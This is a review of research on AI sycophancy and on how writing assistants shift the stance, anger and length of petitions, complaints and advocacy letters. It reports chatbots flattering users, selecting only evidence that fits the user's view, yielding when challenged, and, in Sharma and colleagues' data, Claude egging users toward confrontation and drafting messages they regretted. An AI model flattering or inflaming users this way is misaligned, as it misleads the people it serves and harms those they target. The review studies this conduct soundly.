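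Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people who discussed personal topics with a chatbot over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, but they were more inclined to act on its advice. In another experiment, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

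### Agreement about politics

Petitions and opinion pieces usually concern public issues, and people may be harder to sway on those than on a quarrel with a friend. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and answered the same questions again. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that one group talked to the ordinary model, another to a version that validated their views, and a third to a version that questioned them, while a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 to discuss abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

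Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. A chatbot that merely mirrors a user's stance in conversation can therefore amplify the stance they bring to their writing. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, much as writers in the autocomplete experiments seldom noticed a slant in their own favour.

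The effects came from chatbots instructed to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) that the ordinary models in these experiments had no effect on attitudes, and that even the instructed ones only sometimes did. The experiments are better evidence of what agreement can do than of what happens when someone discusses gun laws with ChatGPT.

The third experiment separated the effects of presenting one-sided facts and validating the user, which agreeable chatbots tend to do together. Some chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others validated or disagreed with the user without giving any. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for making attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that never compliments users could therefore still harden their opinions by mentioning only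 the evidence on their side. This is awkward for advocacy writing because someone who wants help with a petition usually asks for that kind of evidence.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the study of AI personas and writing feedback, found weaker effects in a separate experiment on opinions. Two hundred people discussed a four-day working week, content moderation and single-use plastics with GPT-5.4-mini. Their views moved away from neutral in 28% of discussions with the ordinary model and 26% with a strongly sycophantic version, compared with 19% with an "objective" version that put accuracy before agreement. The versions did not differ reliably in how often people changed their opinions at all. The clearest difference was in confidence, which fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one.

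### Why a careful reasoner can be misled

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a chatbot's agreement can mislead even someone who weighs evidence perfectly, if that person does not realise that the chatbot chose the evidence to fit their opinion.

Suppose the tenant is 60% sure that the landlord is deliberately ignoring the calls. The other possibility is that the letting agent never passed them on. The odds are then 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. The tenant describes the situation three times, the chatbot agrees each time, and the tenant treats each reply as independent evidence with a likelihood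 ratio of 2.

| Agreeable replies | Odds | Tenant's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| One | 3 | 0.75 |
| Two | 6 | 0.86 |
| Three | 12 | 0.92 |

If the chatbot would have agreed whatever the landlord had done, the correct likelihood ratio is 1 and the tenant's belief should stay at 0.60. A partly sycophantic chatbot provides some information. If it agrees with every user who is right and half of those who are wrong, the ratio is 2, and a belief of 0.75 is reasonable after the first reply. But the second and third replies come from the same model and rely on the same one-sided account, so they add almost no information and don't justify the rise from 0.75 to 0.92.

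Batista and Griffiths's argument applies to evidence in general, including examples and facts as well as expressions of agreement. Let h* be the hypothesis the user tells the chatbot and d a new piece of evidence. An unbiased source draws d from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h*), the evidence one would expect if the user were right. A user who mistakes a sycophantic source for an unbiased one will grow more confident in h* whether or not it is true.

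Across many users, these changes cancel out. If d₀ is the evidence people start with and d₁ is what the chatbot adds, the average belief in any hypothesis h afterwards is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

which is the same as before the conversation. Imagine 100 tenants with the same evidence, of whom 60 suspect the landlord and 40 suspect the agent. After enough agreeable conversation, 60 will be nearly certain that it was the landlord and 40 nearly certain that it was the agent. As a group they are no closer to the truth, but none of them has any doubt left.

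The researchers tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind it, which was that all the numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" will feel encouraged by 8-10-12, whereas 2-8-14 would expose the mistake. When GPT-5.1 presented sequences from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. Only 8.4% found it when the model chose sequences to fit their guesses, and 5.9% when it had no instructions about which sequences to choose. The uninstructed model also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately agreeable versions did.

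Another version had instructions to praise participants but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Praise therefore did no detectable extra harm, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts matter more than validation. The puzzle differs greatly from a dispute over damp, though, because few people are attached to a theory about three numbers.

### Evidence that people allow for flattery

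Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that many users do not take agreement at face value, although the Bayesian argument assumes they do. In the experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some after talking to an ordinary AI model, and some after talking to a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

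The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but still did not push people further apart than deciding alone did.

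Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect flattery and discount it. A tenant who assumes that a chatbot will agree with anyone would give its agreement a likelihood ratio of 1 and stay at 0.60. The tenant could still learn from the chatbot if it mentioned that the lease requires repair requests to be in writing. In the experiment, convergence was greater when the AI raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. It was also greater among people who used AI at least weekly, who may have learned to discount praise.

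This is the best test of what ordinary AI advice does, because it compares the advice with no advice. But a leaning formed a minute ago about an unfamiliar task is much easier to revise than a grievance someone has had since October. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats are more like the tenant, though the comparison there was less informative.

### Current models and their training

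Measurements from 2026 show that sycophancy is still common, though the measured rate depends on the test. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions on questions with two possible answers. After a user stated a view, the model gave the matching answer 72–80% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the user's view would be expected to match it 50% of the time. It gave more positive feedback on the same work in 95% of comparisons (excluding ties) when the user said they really liked it, and in 80% when the user said they had written it. A tenant who asks for an opinion on their own letter therefore has reason to discount some of the praise.

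The same model also judged 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. In 25% of them, it found the narrator not at fault in both versions. In such a case, the tenant and the landlord could each consult the model and feel vindicated.

Anthropic found a much lower rate in real requests for personal guidance. Its classifier looked for signs such as Claude giving way when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved. Only 9% of conversations overall contained sycophantic behaviour, but the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Many everyday questions give a chatbot little reason to disagree, while the benchmarks consist of cases that invite agreement. A grievance against a landlord is probably more like a relationship problem than a typical request for guidance, since it involves an absent person whose motives the chatbot has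 to guess.

Newer models do not seem to be getting more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. Features that let chatbots remember their users could change this. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models and found that personal information made them more emotionally aligned with the user. Its effect on how independently the models judged a question depended on the role they were playing.

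The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, which may also make AI prose sound confident. If the people judging replies tend to favour the ones that agree with them, the chatbot will learn to agree, even if no developer intended it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was too sycophantic and published a long explanation of what had gone wrong, which Willison compares to an engineer's report on a system failure.

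*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that should reflect the user's values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model directly on such ratings would probably produce more of this behaviour.

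However, the researchers found that an actual reward model did not simply favour sycophancy. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit it, had Claude generate up to 32 replies to each, and picked the one the reward model scored highest. If the reward model favoured sycophancy, choosing from more replies should have produced more of it, but the rate barely changed. Anthropic had trained this reward model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' preference for agreement without removing the sycophancy already there.

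There also seems to be a limit to how much agreement people want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people rated the objective version lower than the others for respect and satisfaction, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary model. Training on approval may therefore raise sycophancy to about its current level but no further, since more flattery would not improve the ratings.

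### From the conversation to the letter

Almost all of these studies measure what people believe or intend after a conversation, and very few examine what they go on to write. A partial exception is Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined disputes, in which participants read the AI's reply and then wrote a message to the other person. The survey blocked copying and pasting, so they had to type it themselves. In their messages, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

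An AI's verdict can thus change a message it did not help draft. But the analysis was exploratory and again had no neutral group. An apology is also a poor measure for most advocacy writing. The tenant has nothing to apologise for, so it would be more relevant to know whether agreement leads to harsher accusations or larger demands, which Cheng and colleagues did not report.

People often discuss a problem with an assistant and draft a message about it in one sitting. Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify and summarise 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In one group of conversations about legal disputes, institutions and public figures, Claude called people "abusive" or "monsters" and praised confrontational tactics with phrases like "kill shot". This language strengthened users' grievances as well as mirroring them. Users repeated Claude's descriptions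 to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbours, institutions and others.

In another group, about 50 users sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or helped word, and many regretted it almost immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of all conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They regard this as a minimum because regret is counted only if the user returns to the same conversation and expresses it.

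That figure would not include people who never doubt a message. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users sent confrontational messages or filed documents, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret.

The messages that people regretted were mostly personal, and it is unclear from the summaries whether they were harsher than what the senders would have written alone. Sharma and colleagues discuss advocacy only in a thought experiment, in which someone who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on plans to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, they have acted against their values even though the AI has not changed what they believe.

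*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* includes the closest experiment to the tenant's situation, a writing task in which 198 people wrote two complaint emails. One was to a shop that had sent cheaper headphones than they had ordered, and the other was to a property manager about noisy upstairs neighbours. The AI commented on their drafts but could not rewrite them. An AI grader scored the emails for quality, but nobody measured how angry or one-sided they were. The researchers collected both the first and final drafts, so readers could still rate them for stance and anger.

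## Why the studies reach different answers

Two of the largest findings about AI-assisted writing seem to contradict each other. Röttger and colleagues found that assistants made political paragraphs more extreme, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on a chatbot wrote more neutral essays. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, as the table shows. It also includes three other studies.

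| Study | What the assistant received | Issue | Models | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | A rating, reasons or a paragraph from the writer | 100 British political propositions | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o | Readers' ratings | More extreme and confident, less angry |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, essays | Whatever the participant typed | Money and happiness | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o as judge | More neutral among heavy users |
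| Abdulhai and colleagues, revisions | A full draft, usually with an expert's comments | Self-driving cars | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku | Embeddings, word counts, examples | Towards support for the cars |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | A finished post or a single sentence | 13 contested topics | Nine models | Classifiers' scores | Towards one side, depending on the topic |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The text so far, plus hidden instructions to take a side | Standardised testing and four other issues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Survey of the writers | Towards the side in the instructions |

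Any of the middle columns could account for the differences in the last one.

### What the assistant was told

In the British experiment, the model always received some indication of the writer's position. The American chatbot received only what people typed, and someone who asks "How does money lead to happiness?" has not said what they think. It makes sense for a model to cover both sides when it hasn't been given a position to argue for.

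The Swedish test by Bruinsma and colleagues supports this explanation because it varied the request but kept the models and issues the same. ChatGPT's model usually wrote balanced text, but it nearly always argued against a proposal when the request described it as a bad idea. The test had no human writers, so it doesn't show what people would send.

How much a model changes a person's position also depends on how much material it has to work from. In the British study, the average distortion across the 20 scales was less than half as large when the model rewrote a whole paragraph as when it had only a rating. Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar pattern in revisions, where models changed an essay's meaning most when asked to expand it or to complete it from its first paragraph.

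Extremity rose most when the model worked from bullet points, even though a bare rating gives it less information. Röttger and colleagues therefore used only bullet points in a later study, where ordinary AI paragraphs seemed 7.4 points more extreme than the writers' own, compared with 4.3 in the main experiment. A third of the main experiment's AI paragraphs were written from bullet points. If those also seemed about 7.4 points more extreme, the rest averaged less than 3.

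The results may differ because a rating of 65 out of 100 shows how strongly the writer agrees, while a list of reasons shows only which side the writer is on. "Damp harms children" and "landlords ignore phone calls" could come from a mild supporter of the petition about damp housing or a furious one. Given only those reasons, a model may produce text that suits the furious supporter.

Models also seem to steer positions more when they draft from a little material than when they improve finished text. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested both tasks on only one topic, abortion, having models improve finished posts and draft new ones from single sentences. When Gemma 3 12B improved posts against abortion, 16.6% of the results supported it. When it drafted posts from sentences against abortion, 43.5% did. The figures for GPT-5.6 Luna were 5.6% and 18.6%, and the other seven models also reversed the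 original position more often when drafting. The posts and sentences came from different collections, so some of this gap may be due to the material rather than the task.

### Where the writer started

The effects in the British study varied widely between writers, which the averages don't show. AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident, but by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. On all 20 scales, AI either raised low scores more than high ones or lowered high scores more than low ones.

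This suggests that assistants pull writers towards a common level of confidence. The formula for tempering and steering can describe this if x now stands for the confidence of the writer's own paragraph and ν for the common level. The change is then

y − x = (1 − m)(ν − x)

which is large when the writer is far below ν, shrinks as they approach it, and becomes negative above it. Since even the confident writers gained a little, the common level must be higher than where they started. For anger, it must be low, because the average fell. The average drop of 3.2 points probably conceals a much larger one among the angriest writers. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar in workplace emails, where the messages furthest from the models' formal, empathetic style changed the most.

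Part of the gap between 18.3 and 2.6 may be a statistical artefact. A paragraph that happened to get harsh readers would count as unconfident, and the AI version would then tend to score higher with other readers even if its wording were no firmer. Confident paragraphs also have less room to rise on a 100-point scale. But each paragraph had about ten readers, which limits the effect of chance, and a difference of nearly 16 points seems too large to be explained entirely by these effects.

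If the assistant moves letters toward a common level, it would add little confidence to the tenant's already blunt letter about the damp wall, but would remove much of its anger. It would make an apologetic neighbour's letter about the same problem much firmer. It is less certain that stance works this way. Extremity follows the general pattern, so mild positions should become more extreme by a larger amount than strong ones, but this does not show that assistants leave the strongest positions unchanged or soften them.

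A common level of firmness cannot by itself explain the neutral essays. If assistants make mild positions firmer, people with lukewarm opinions about money should have written firmer essays, not more neutral ones. The essays could also be more neutral because the heavy users had weaker opinions to begin with. The British experiment avoids this problem because it compares two paragraphs by the same person.

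### What the researchers measured

Readers in the British study placed each paragraph on a scale, so the researchers could calculate its distance from the midpoint. Abdulhai and colleagues instead report how many essays were for, against or neutral. An essay that goes from mildly to strongly "for" stays in the same category, so the counts can show essays becoming neutral but not becoming more extreme.

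Both results are unlikely to be true of the same texts, though in principle they could be. A chatbot would have to make some essays neutral and the rest extreme enough to raise the average distance from the midpoint. If 40 of every 100 unaided essays are neutral and the other 60 are 20 points from the midpoint, the average distance is 12. A 68.9% increase would make about 68 essays neutral. The remaining 32 would have to average 37.5 points from the midpoint, nearly twice as far as before, just to keep the overall average at 12.

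Using a model as judge doesn't obviously explain the difference either. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 rated ordinary disagreement as stronger than people did, an error that would make essays seem less neutral. GPT-4o also judged both groups' essays, so a general bias should largely cancel out. GPT-4o could produce a false difference only if it judged AI prose differently, perhaps by mistaking a polite concession for neutrality. Human readers could check this by rating the same 100 essays.

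Differences in measurement better explain the conflicting results on emotion. The models' revisions of the student essays contained more negative words, yet British readers found AI-assisted writers less angry. One student mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". GPT-5-mini changed this to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". A dictionary-based count would probably find a negative word in each version, but the second omits the woman and most of the blame. A text can therefore keep its negative words and still sound much calmer.

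Surveys of writers measure something different. The experiments that Dolan describes measured changes in people's opinions, which can shift without their text becoming any more extreme. The earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues measured both opinions and text, and the effect differed in size but not in direction.

A classifier can score a text as taking a stronger stance when only its wording has become clearer. This error could look like amplification, but it could not produce the one-sided tilt that Tsirtsis and colleagues found.

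### The issue and the model's leaning

The direction of an assistant's edits depends on the issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the same models the same instructions on every topic, and the edits favoured feminism but not atheism. When they told Gemma 3 12B to hold increasingly conservative views, its tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. This tests whether a model's leaning affects its edits, because the posts and the model stayed the same.

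The essay topic may also explain why Abdulhai and colleagues found neutrality in one study and a shift towards support in the other. GPT-4o-mini's own answer on money and happiness was that the relationship is complicated. The revised essays on self-driving cars tended to favour the technology. In both cases the text may have moved towards what the model would have written on its own, although the studies also used different models and tasks.

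The British result is harder to explain this way. In the first section's example of steering, the supporter of the damp petition ends up 0.24 from the midpoint and the opponent 0.08, so the average distance falls from 0.20 to 0.16. With equal numbers on each side, steering therefore looks like tempering. In this example, it would look like amplification only if more than three quarters of the writers were already on the assistant's side.

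Röttger and colleagues chose equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing propositions, which makes such an imbalance less likely but does not rule it out, because British adults could still agree with most of the left-wing propositions and disagree with most of the right-wing ones, or the reverse. Comparing how much extremity changed among supporters and opponents of each proposition would show whether steering contributed.

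The choice of model probably matters less. Averaged over the 20 scales, the distortion was 8.4 points for both Claude and ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek. The three differed in the size of many individual effects, but no two shifted any measure in clearly opposite directions. One of the three was a version of GPT-4o, and the American essay experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family. It would be surprising if one of these two models tended to amplify positions and the other to temper them.

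### One rule that would fit

Most of these results would make sense if assistants pull a text towards what they would have written themselves in response to the same request. The formula y = mx + (1 − m)ν can express this if ν varies with the request and the issue. The table below again uses invented numbers. The writer's stance always has a weight of 0.8, and only ν changes.

| What the assistant has to go on | ν | Supporter at 0.70 | Opponent at 0.30 | Result |
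|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's side, but not how strongly they hold it | 0.9 for the supporter, 0.1 for the opponent | 0.74 | 0.26 | Amplifies |
| An open question | 0.5 for both | 0.66 | 0.34 | Tempers |
| A text whose side is unclear, on an issue where the model leans in favour | 0.9 for both | 0.74 | 0.42 | Steers |

Amplification no longer requires a weight above 1, because the assistant pulls writers on each side towards a firm position for that side. This also limits amplification, so a campaigner who starts at 0.95 would end slightly milder, at 0.94. The more text a writer supplies, the closer the weight should be to 1 and the less the assistant should change the writer's position.

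The evidence for these parts is uneven. Röttger and colleagues assigned the kind of input at random, so there is good evidence that supplying more text affects the result, at least for distortion in general. The tests with liberal and conservative instructions support the claim that a model's leaning affects the direction of its edits. The contrast between a stated position and an open question is well supported only for text that models write from scratch. For people writing with an assistant, the results are compatible with that contrast and with the idea of a common level for stance, but they aren't strong evidence for either.

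None of these studies varied enough of the factors together to reproduce both the extreme paragraphs and the neutral essays. The assistant was never given an open question in the British experiment or a recorded position in the American one. The rule also doesn't account for how writers respond to a draft. A committed campaigner may ask for a stronger version of a balanced draft, while someone with no firm view may send the draft unchanged.

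## What happens to petitions and complaints written with AI

In most experiments so far, people wrote for researchers, on topics the researchers had chosen. On Change.org, the largest online petition service, people write about their own causes and need signatures. In 2023 the site added a writing assistant that uses an OpenAI model to draft a petition from a user's short description of a cause.

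Change.org fully launched its AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023, and in Australia eleven weeks later. The delay created a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control divide people into groups much as an experimenter would. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used the delay to measure the tool's effects, drawing on 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024.

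### Longer petitions, but no more support

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the typical petition grew by 60 words in the three countries with the tool and by 6 words in Australia (these numbers are invented). The 6 words reflect whatever was changing everywhere, such as the spread of ChatGPT, so the tool's estimated effect is the other 54. This estimate is valid only if petitions in all four countries would have changed in parallel without the tool, as they had for the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing it.

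The comparison measures the effect of having access to the tool rather than using it. In the last full week before Australia also got access, the researchers' detector classed 68% of petitions in the three countries as AI-written, compared with 28% in Australia, where some people were presumably using ChatGPT. The tool therefore probably had a larger effect on the people who used it than the averages below show.

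Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer. The reading level rose by 1.49 US school grades, from about grade 8. Petitions also became more alike, with the average similarity of their embeddings rising 23%. Paid raters compared samples from before and after the launch and found the later petitions better written and more persuasive, by nearly a standard deviation on each measure.

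None of this won the petitions more support. Only 39% of petitions on the site reached ten signatures, and 35% ever received a comment, which people can leave only after signing. With access to the tool, the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, but this change was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3). The tool may have done some harm or none, but it is unlikely to have helped much. The share reaching ten signatures also fell in the main analysis, though two of the alternative analyses found no clear change.

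Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who posted a second petition at least six months after their first. Those who gained access to the tool in between had 25% lower odds of receiving a comment on their second petition, but the results for the other repeat writers are a reason to interpret this figure cautiously.

| Access to the tool | Length of second petition compared with first | Odds of a comment compared with first |
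|---|---|---|
| For neither petition | 6% longer | 18% lower (not significant) |
| For the second only | 39% longer | 25% lower |
| For both | 7% longer | 34% lower |

The odds fell the most for people who had the tool both times, who should have seen little change if the tool had caused the fall. Second petitions may do worse, partly because a lucky first attempt is hard to repeat. The jump in length is better evidence of the tool's influence, because it is large only where access changed.

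The researchers suggest three reasons why better prose did not bring more support. First, the tool may improve the wording without improving the substance. A draft based on a one-line description contains little local knowledge, and petition titles did become slightly less concrete. Second, readers may suspect AI and hold it against the petition, although Change.org did not tell readers about the tool during the eleven weeks. Third, people may feel less attached to a petition they did not write and do less to promote it. Petitions depend heavily on friends, social media and news coverage for signatures, so less promotion could easily cancel out the benefit of better wording.

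The third explanation fits another of the study's results. Before the tool arrived, well-written petitions were more likely to receive comments, but afterwards the link disappeared or even reversed. People who worked hard on the text probably also worked hard to share it. Because the tool produces good prose without that effort, good prose is no longer a sign of a committed author. However, the researchers had no data on how often people shared their petitions. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers found AI-assisted paragraphs more persuasive, but they were paid to read them, whereas petitioners have to attract readers themselves.

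### From "stop" to "implement"

Corpus and colleagues did not measure stance or anger, so their study cannot show whether petitions became more extreme, but the petition titles give some clues about tone. Before the tool was introduced, the most common verbs in titles were short ones such as "stop" and "let". Afterwards, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent, and the share of titles containing "implement" rose from under 1% to between 4% and 5%. In Australia, the big increase came only when the tool became available there, which is good evidence that the tool caused it.

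"Stop" remained about as common as before, so the administrative verbs did not replace the language of protest. In an invented example, "Stop landlords ignoring damp" might become "Implement Stricter Housing Standards". The new demand is broader because it covers every kind of defect, but the accusation against landlords and the mention of damp are gone.

The researchers also scored the petitions with software that counts positive and negative words. Positive wording increased after the launch, while the typical amount of negative wording stayed about the same. The increase fits the more hopeful tone that British readers noticed in AI-assisted paragraphs, but word counts measure anger poorly. This comparison also had no control group, so other changes between 2022 and 2024 may have contributed.

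A single supplier can change the wording of many petitions at once. In mid-2024, Change.org briefly switched its tool to a different model, and petitions became noticeably shorter until it switched back. By early 2026, some visitors to the home page could no longer choose to start a petition without AI.

### How much of the rise in complaints is due to AI

The number of people writing petitions did not increase after the Change.org launch. But complaints to public bodies have risen steeply, and many officials blame AI.

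The best British figures come from the ombudsmen, who investigate complaints that people have failed to resolve directly with an organisation. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* reports 27,625 complaints about English authorities in 2025–26, up 33% on the year before. Complaints about benefits and tax rose by 65%, and housing complaints by 46%. The Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, attributed the overall rise to failing services and a loss of public confidence, and did not mention AI when announcing the figures.

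The outcomes partly support Clarke's explanation. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation "once-in-a-generation" chance to fix public services*, the service investigated 4,335 complaints and upheld 3,707, or 86%. The upheld complaints described real failures, whether or not AI helped write them. But the service decided 22,006 complaints in total, so about four in five never reached a full investigation. Any unfounded complaints that AI had encouraged would mostly be among those.

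Other large increases also have several possible causes. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to The Property Ombudsman rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. The article lists AI alongside greater awareness of consumer rights and housing reform, including the Renters' Rights Act. The Housing Ombudsman (2026) also reports that more residents are bringing complaints, while more landlords are resolving problems properly before they reach the ombudsman. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Commissioner warns of FOI risk following 83% rise in appeals* concerns freedom of information, the public's right to see official documents. That rise could reflect more AI-written requests, more refusals by public bodies, or both.

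Disputes at work have followed the same trend. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, cites a 39% increase in people filing complaints against their employers at tribunals in the year to March 2026. Some hearings are now listed for 2029. Freedman argues that AI is clearly important in such surges but may not be their only cause. The tribunal total does not show how many claimants used AI or whether their claims became harsher, and it leaves out grievances that employers settle internally.

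The rest of the British and Irish evidence consists mainly of officials' impressions. Newport City Council describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing" (Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload*). In its annual report on social services complaints, Rhondda Cynon Taf Council, also in Wales, notes an increase in the likely use of AI (Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). The use is only "likely" because staff usually have to judge it from a text's style alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also linked a surge in complaints to people compiling them with AI (Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

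Members of Parliament also face growing casework, which Lilly (2026), in *Casework Crisis*, describes as stopping them from fulfilling their other roles. Davey (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *The Slop Gap*, that AI is partly responsible because writing to an MP used to take time, effort and some knowledge of how government works. This is plausible, but the argument is based on incentives rather than a count of letters.

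The broadest survey is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). It covers 2,288 services in 12 countries and includes 84 cases in which an official or another reputable source attributed a change in demand to AI. Officials did so in 58 of these cases. Some German social courts, for example, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

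Schmitz and colleagues say that their method cannot establish what caused the increases, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released. They also argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials read similar news about AI and may find it more comfortable to blame a chatbot than a deteriorating service. The survey is good evidence that AI is adding to the load in some places, but not that it accounts for most of any particular rise.

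*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analyses about 2.8 million US federal civil cases to study plaintiffs who sue without a lawyer. Their share of cases had been almost flat for years, but it began to rise by about three percentage points a year after ChatGPT's release. The average number of such cases per quarter rose from 4,152 before the release to 6,423 after it, so as a rough estimate, the extra cases make up about 35% of the new total.

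Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in the text of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The measure combines unusually even sentence lengths, words that AI models favour and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score highly. In two large categories of case, the share of high-scoring complaints rose 13.9 percentage points above that baseline among those written freely instead of on a court form.

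Even if none of those plaintiffs would have sued without AI, visible AI drafting would account for only about two fifths of the extra cases. The two percentages behind this estimate cover different sets of cases, and AI's contribution could be larger because the measure doesn't count people who rewrote the AI's draft or only asked it for advice.

### More pages and more law

These sources cover the length and complexity of complaints much more than their anger. Schmitz and colleagues classed 90% of their cases as involving longer or more complex requests, 60% as involving more requests, and half as involving both. In 87% of cases, AI helped people produce legally sophisticated text cheaply. Some letters to the German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

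The American complaints show the same tendency on a smaller scale. Those with signs of AI had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in other complaints from the same period. On standard court forms, the complaints with signs of AI had the lower median, which suggests that set questions leave less room for this kind of escalation.

New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman, in *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026), gives the most detailed official description of complaints written with AI. It says that AI can help people who struggle to express a concern, but can also make a complaint too complex, emphasize insignificant details and add irrelevant or inaccurate information. Investigators find some of these complaints unfocused and slow to deal with. The guidance advises people to be clear and concise. Irish data protection officials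 have similarly asked for "something short and to the point".

Neither Schmitz and colleagues nor Cohen-Sasson counted separate allegations or demands, but the description from New Zealand suggests that complaints written with AI contain more of them. The tenant's letter about the damp could therefore escalate without becoming angrier. An assistant might turn six blunt sentences into three courteous pages that cite several laws, mention a broken light in the hallway and request compensation under four headings. The landlord might find that letter harder to answer than the original.

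Officials' impressions probably exaggerate this pattern. A long letter full of legal citations from someone who is evidently not a lawyer looks like the work of AI. If another person uses AI to turn an abusive rant into five polite sentences, the result looks like an ordinary good letter, so officials don't count it as AI-written. Evidence from complaints departments can therefore show that AI makes some complaints longer and more legalistic, but it would miss many that AI has tempered.

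### Access and results

A rise in complaints can be a good sign. People put up with poor treatment partly because complaining is hard. They have to learn the rules, write in an unfamiliar style and keep going after repeated rejections. When complaining gets easier, people do it more, even without AI. For example, when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, according to research cited by Schmitz and colleagues.

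This may be why AI has coincided with more lawsuits but not more petitions. The median petition on Change.org was only 110 words long before the tool arrived, and anyone willing to start one could probably write that much. But filing a lawsuit takes knowledge that most people lack. Schmitz and colleagues expect the largest surges where money is at stake and difficult paperwork used to keep people away.

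The American records provide some evidence of wider access to the courts. Plaintiffs whose complaints showed signs of AI were more likely than others to appear in the data for the first time. They had court fee waivers at a similar rate, so they were not clearly poorer than other plaintiffs, and their cases did no better.

| Complaints written without a court form | Signs of AI | No signs of AI |
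|---|---|---|
| First appearance of this plaintiff in the data | 79.4% | 70.2% |
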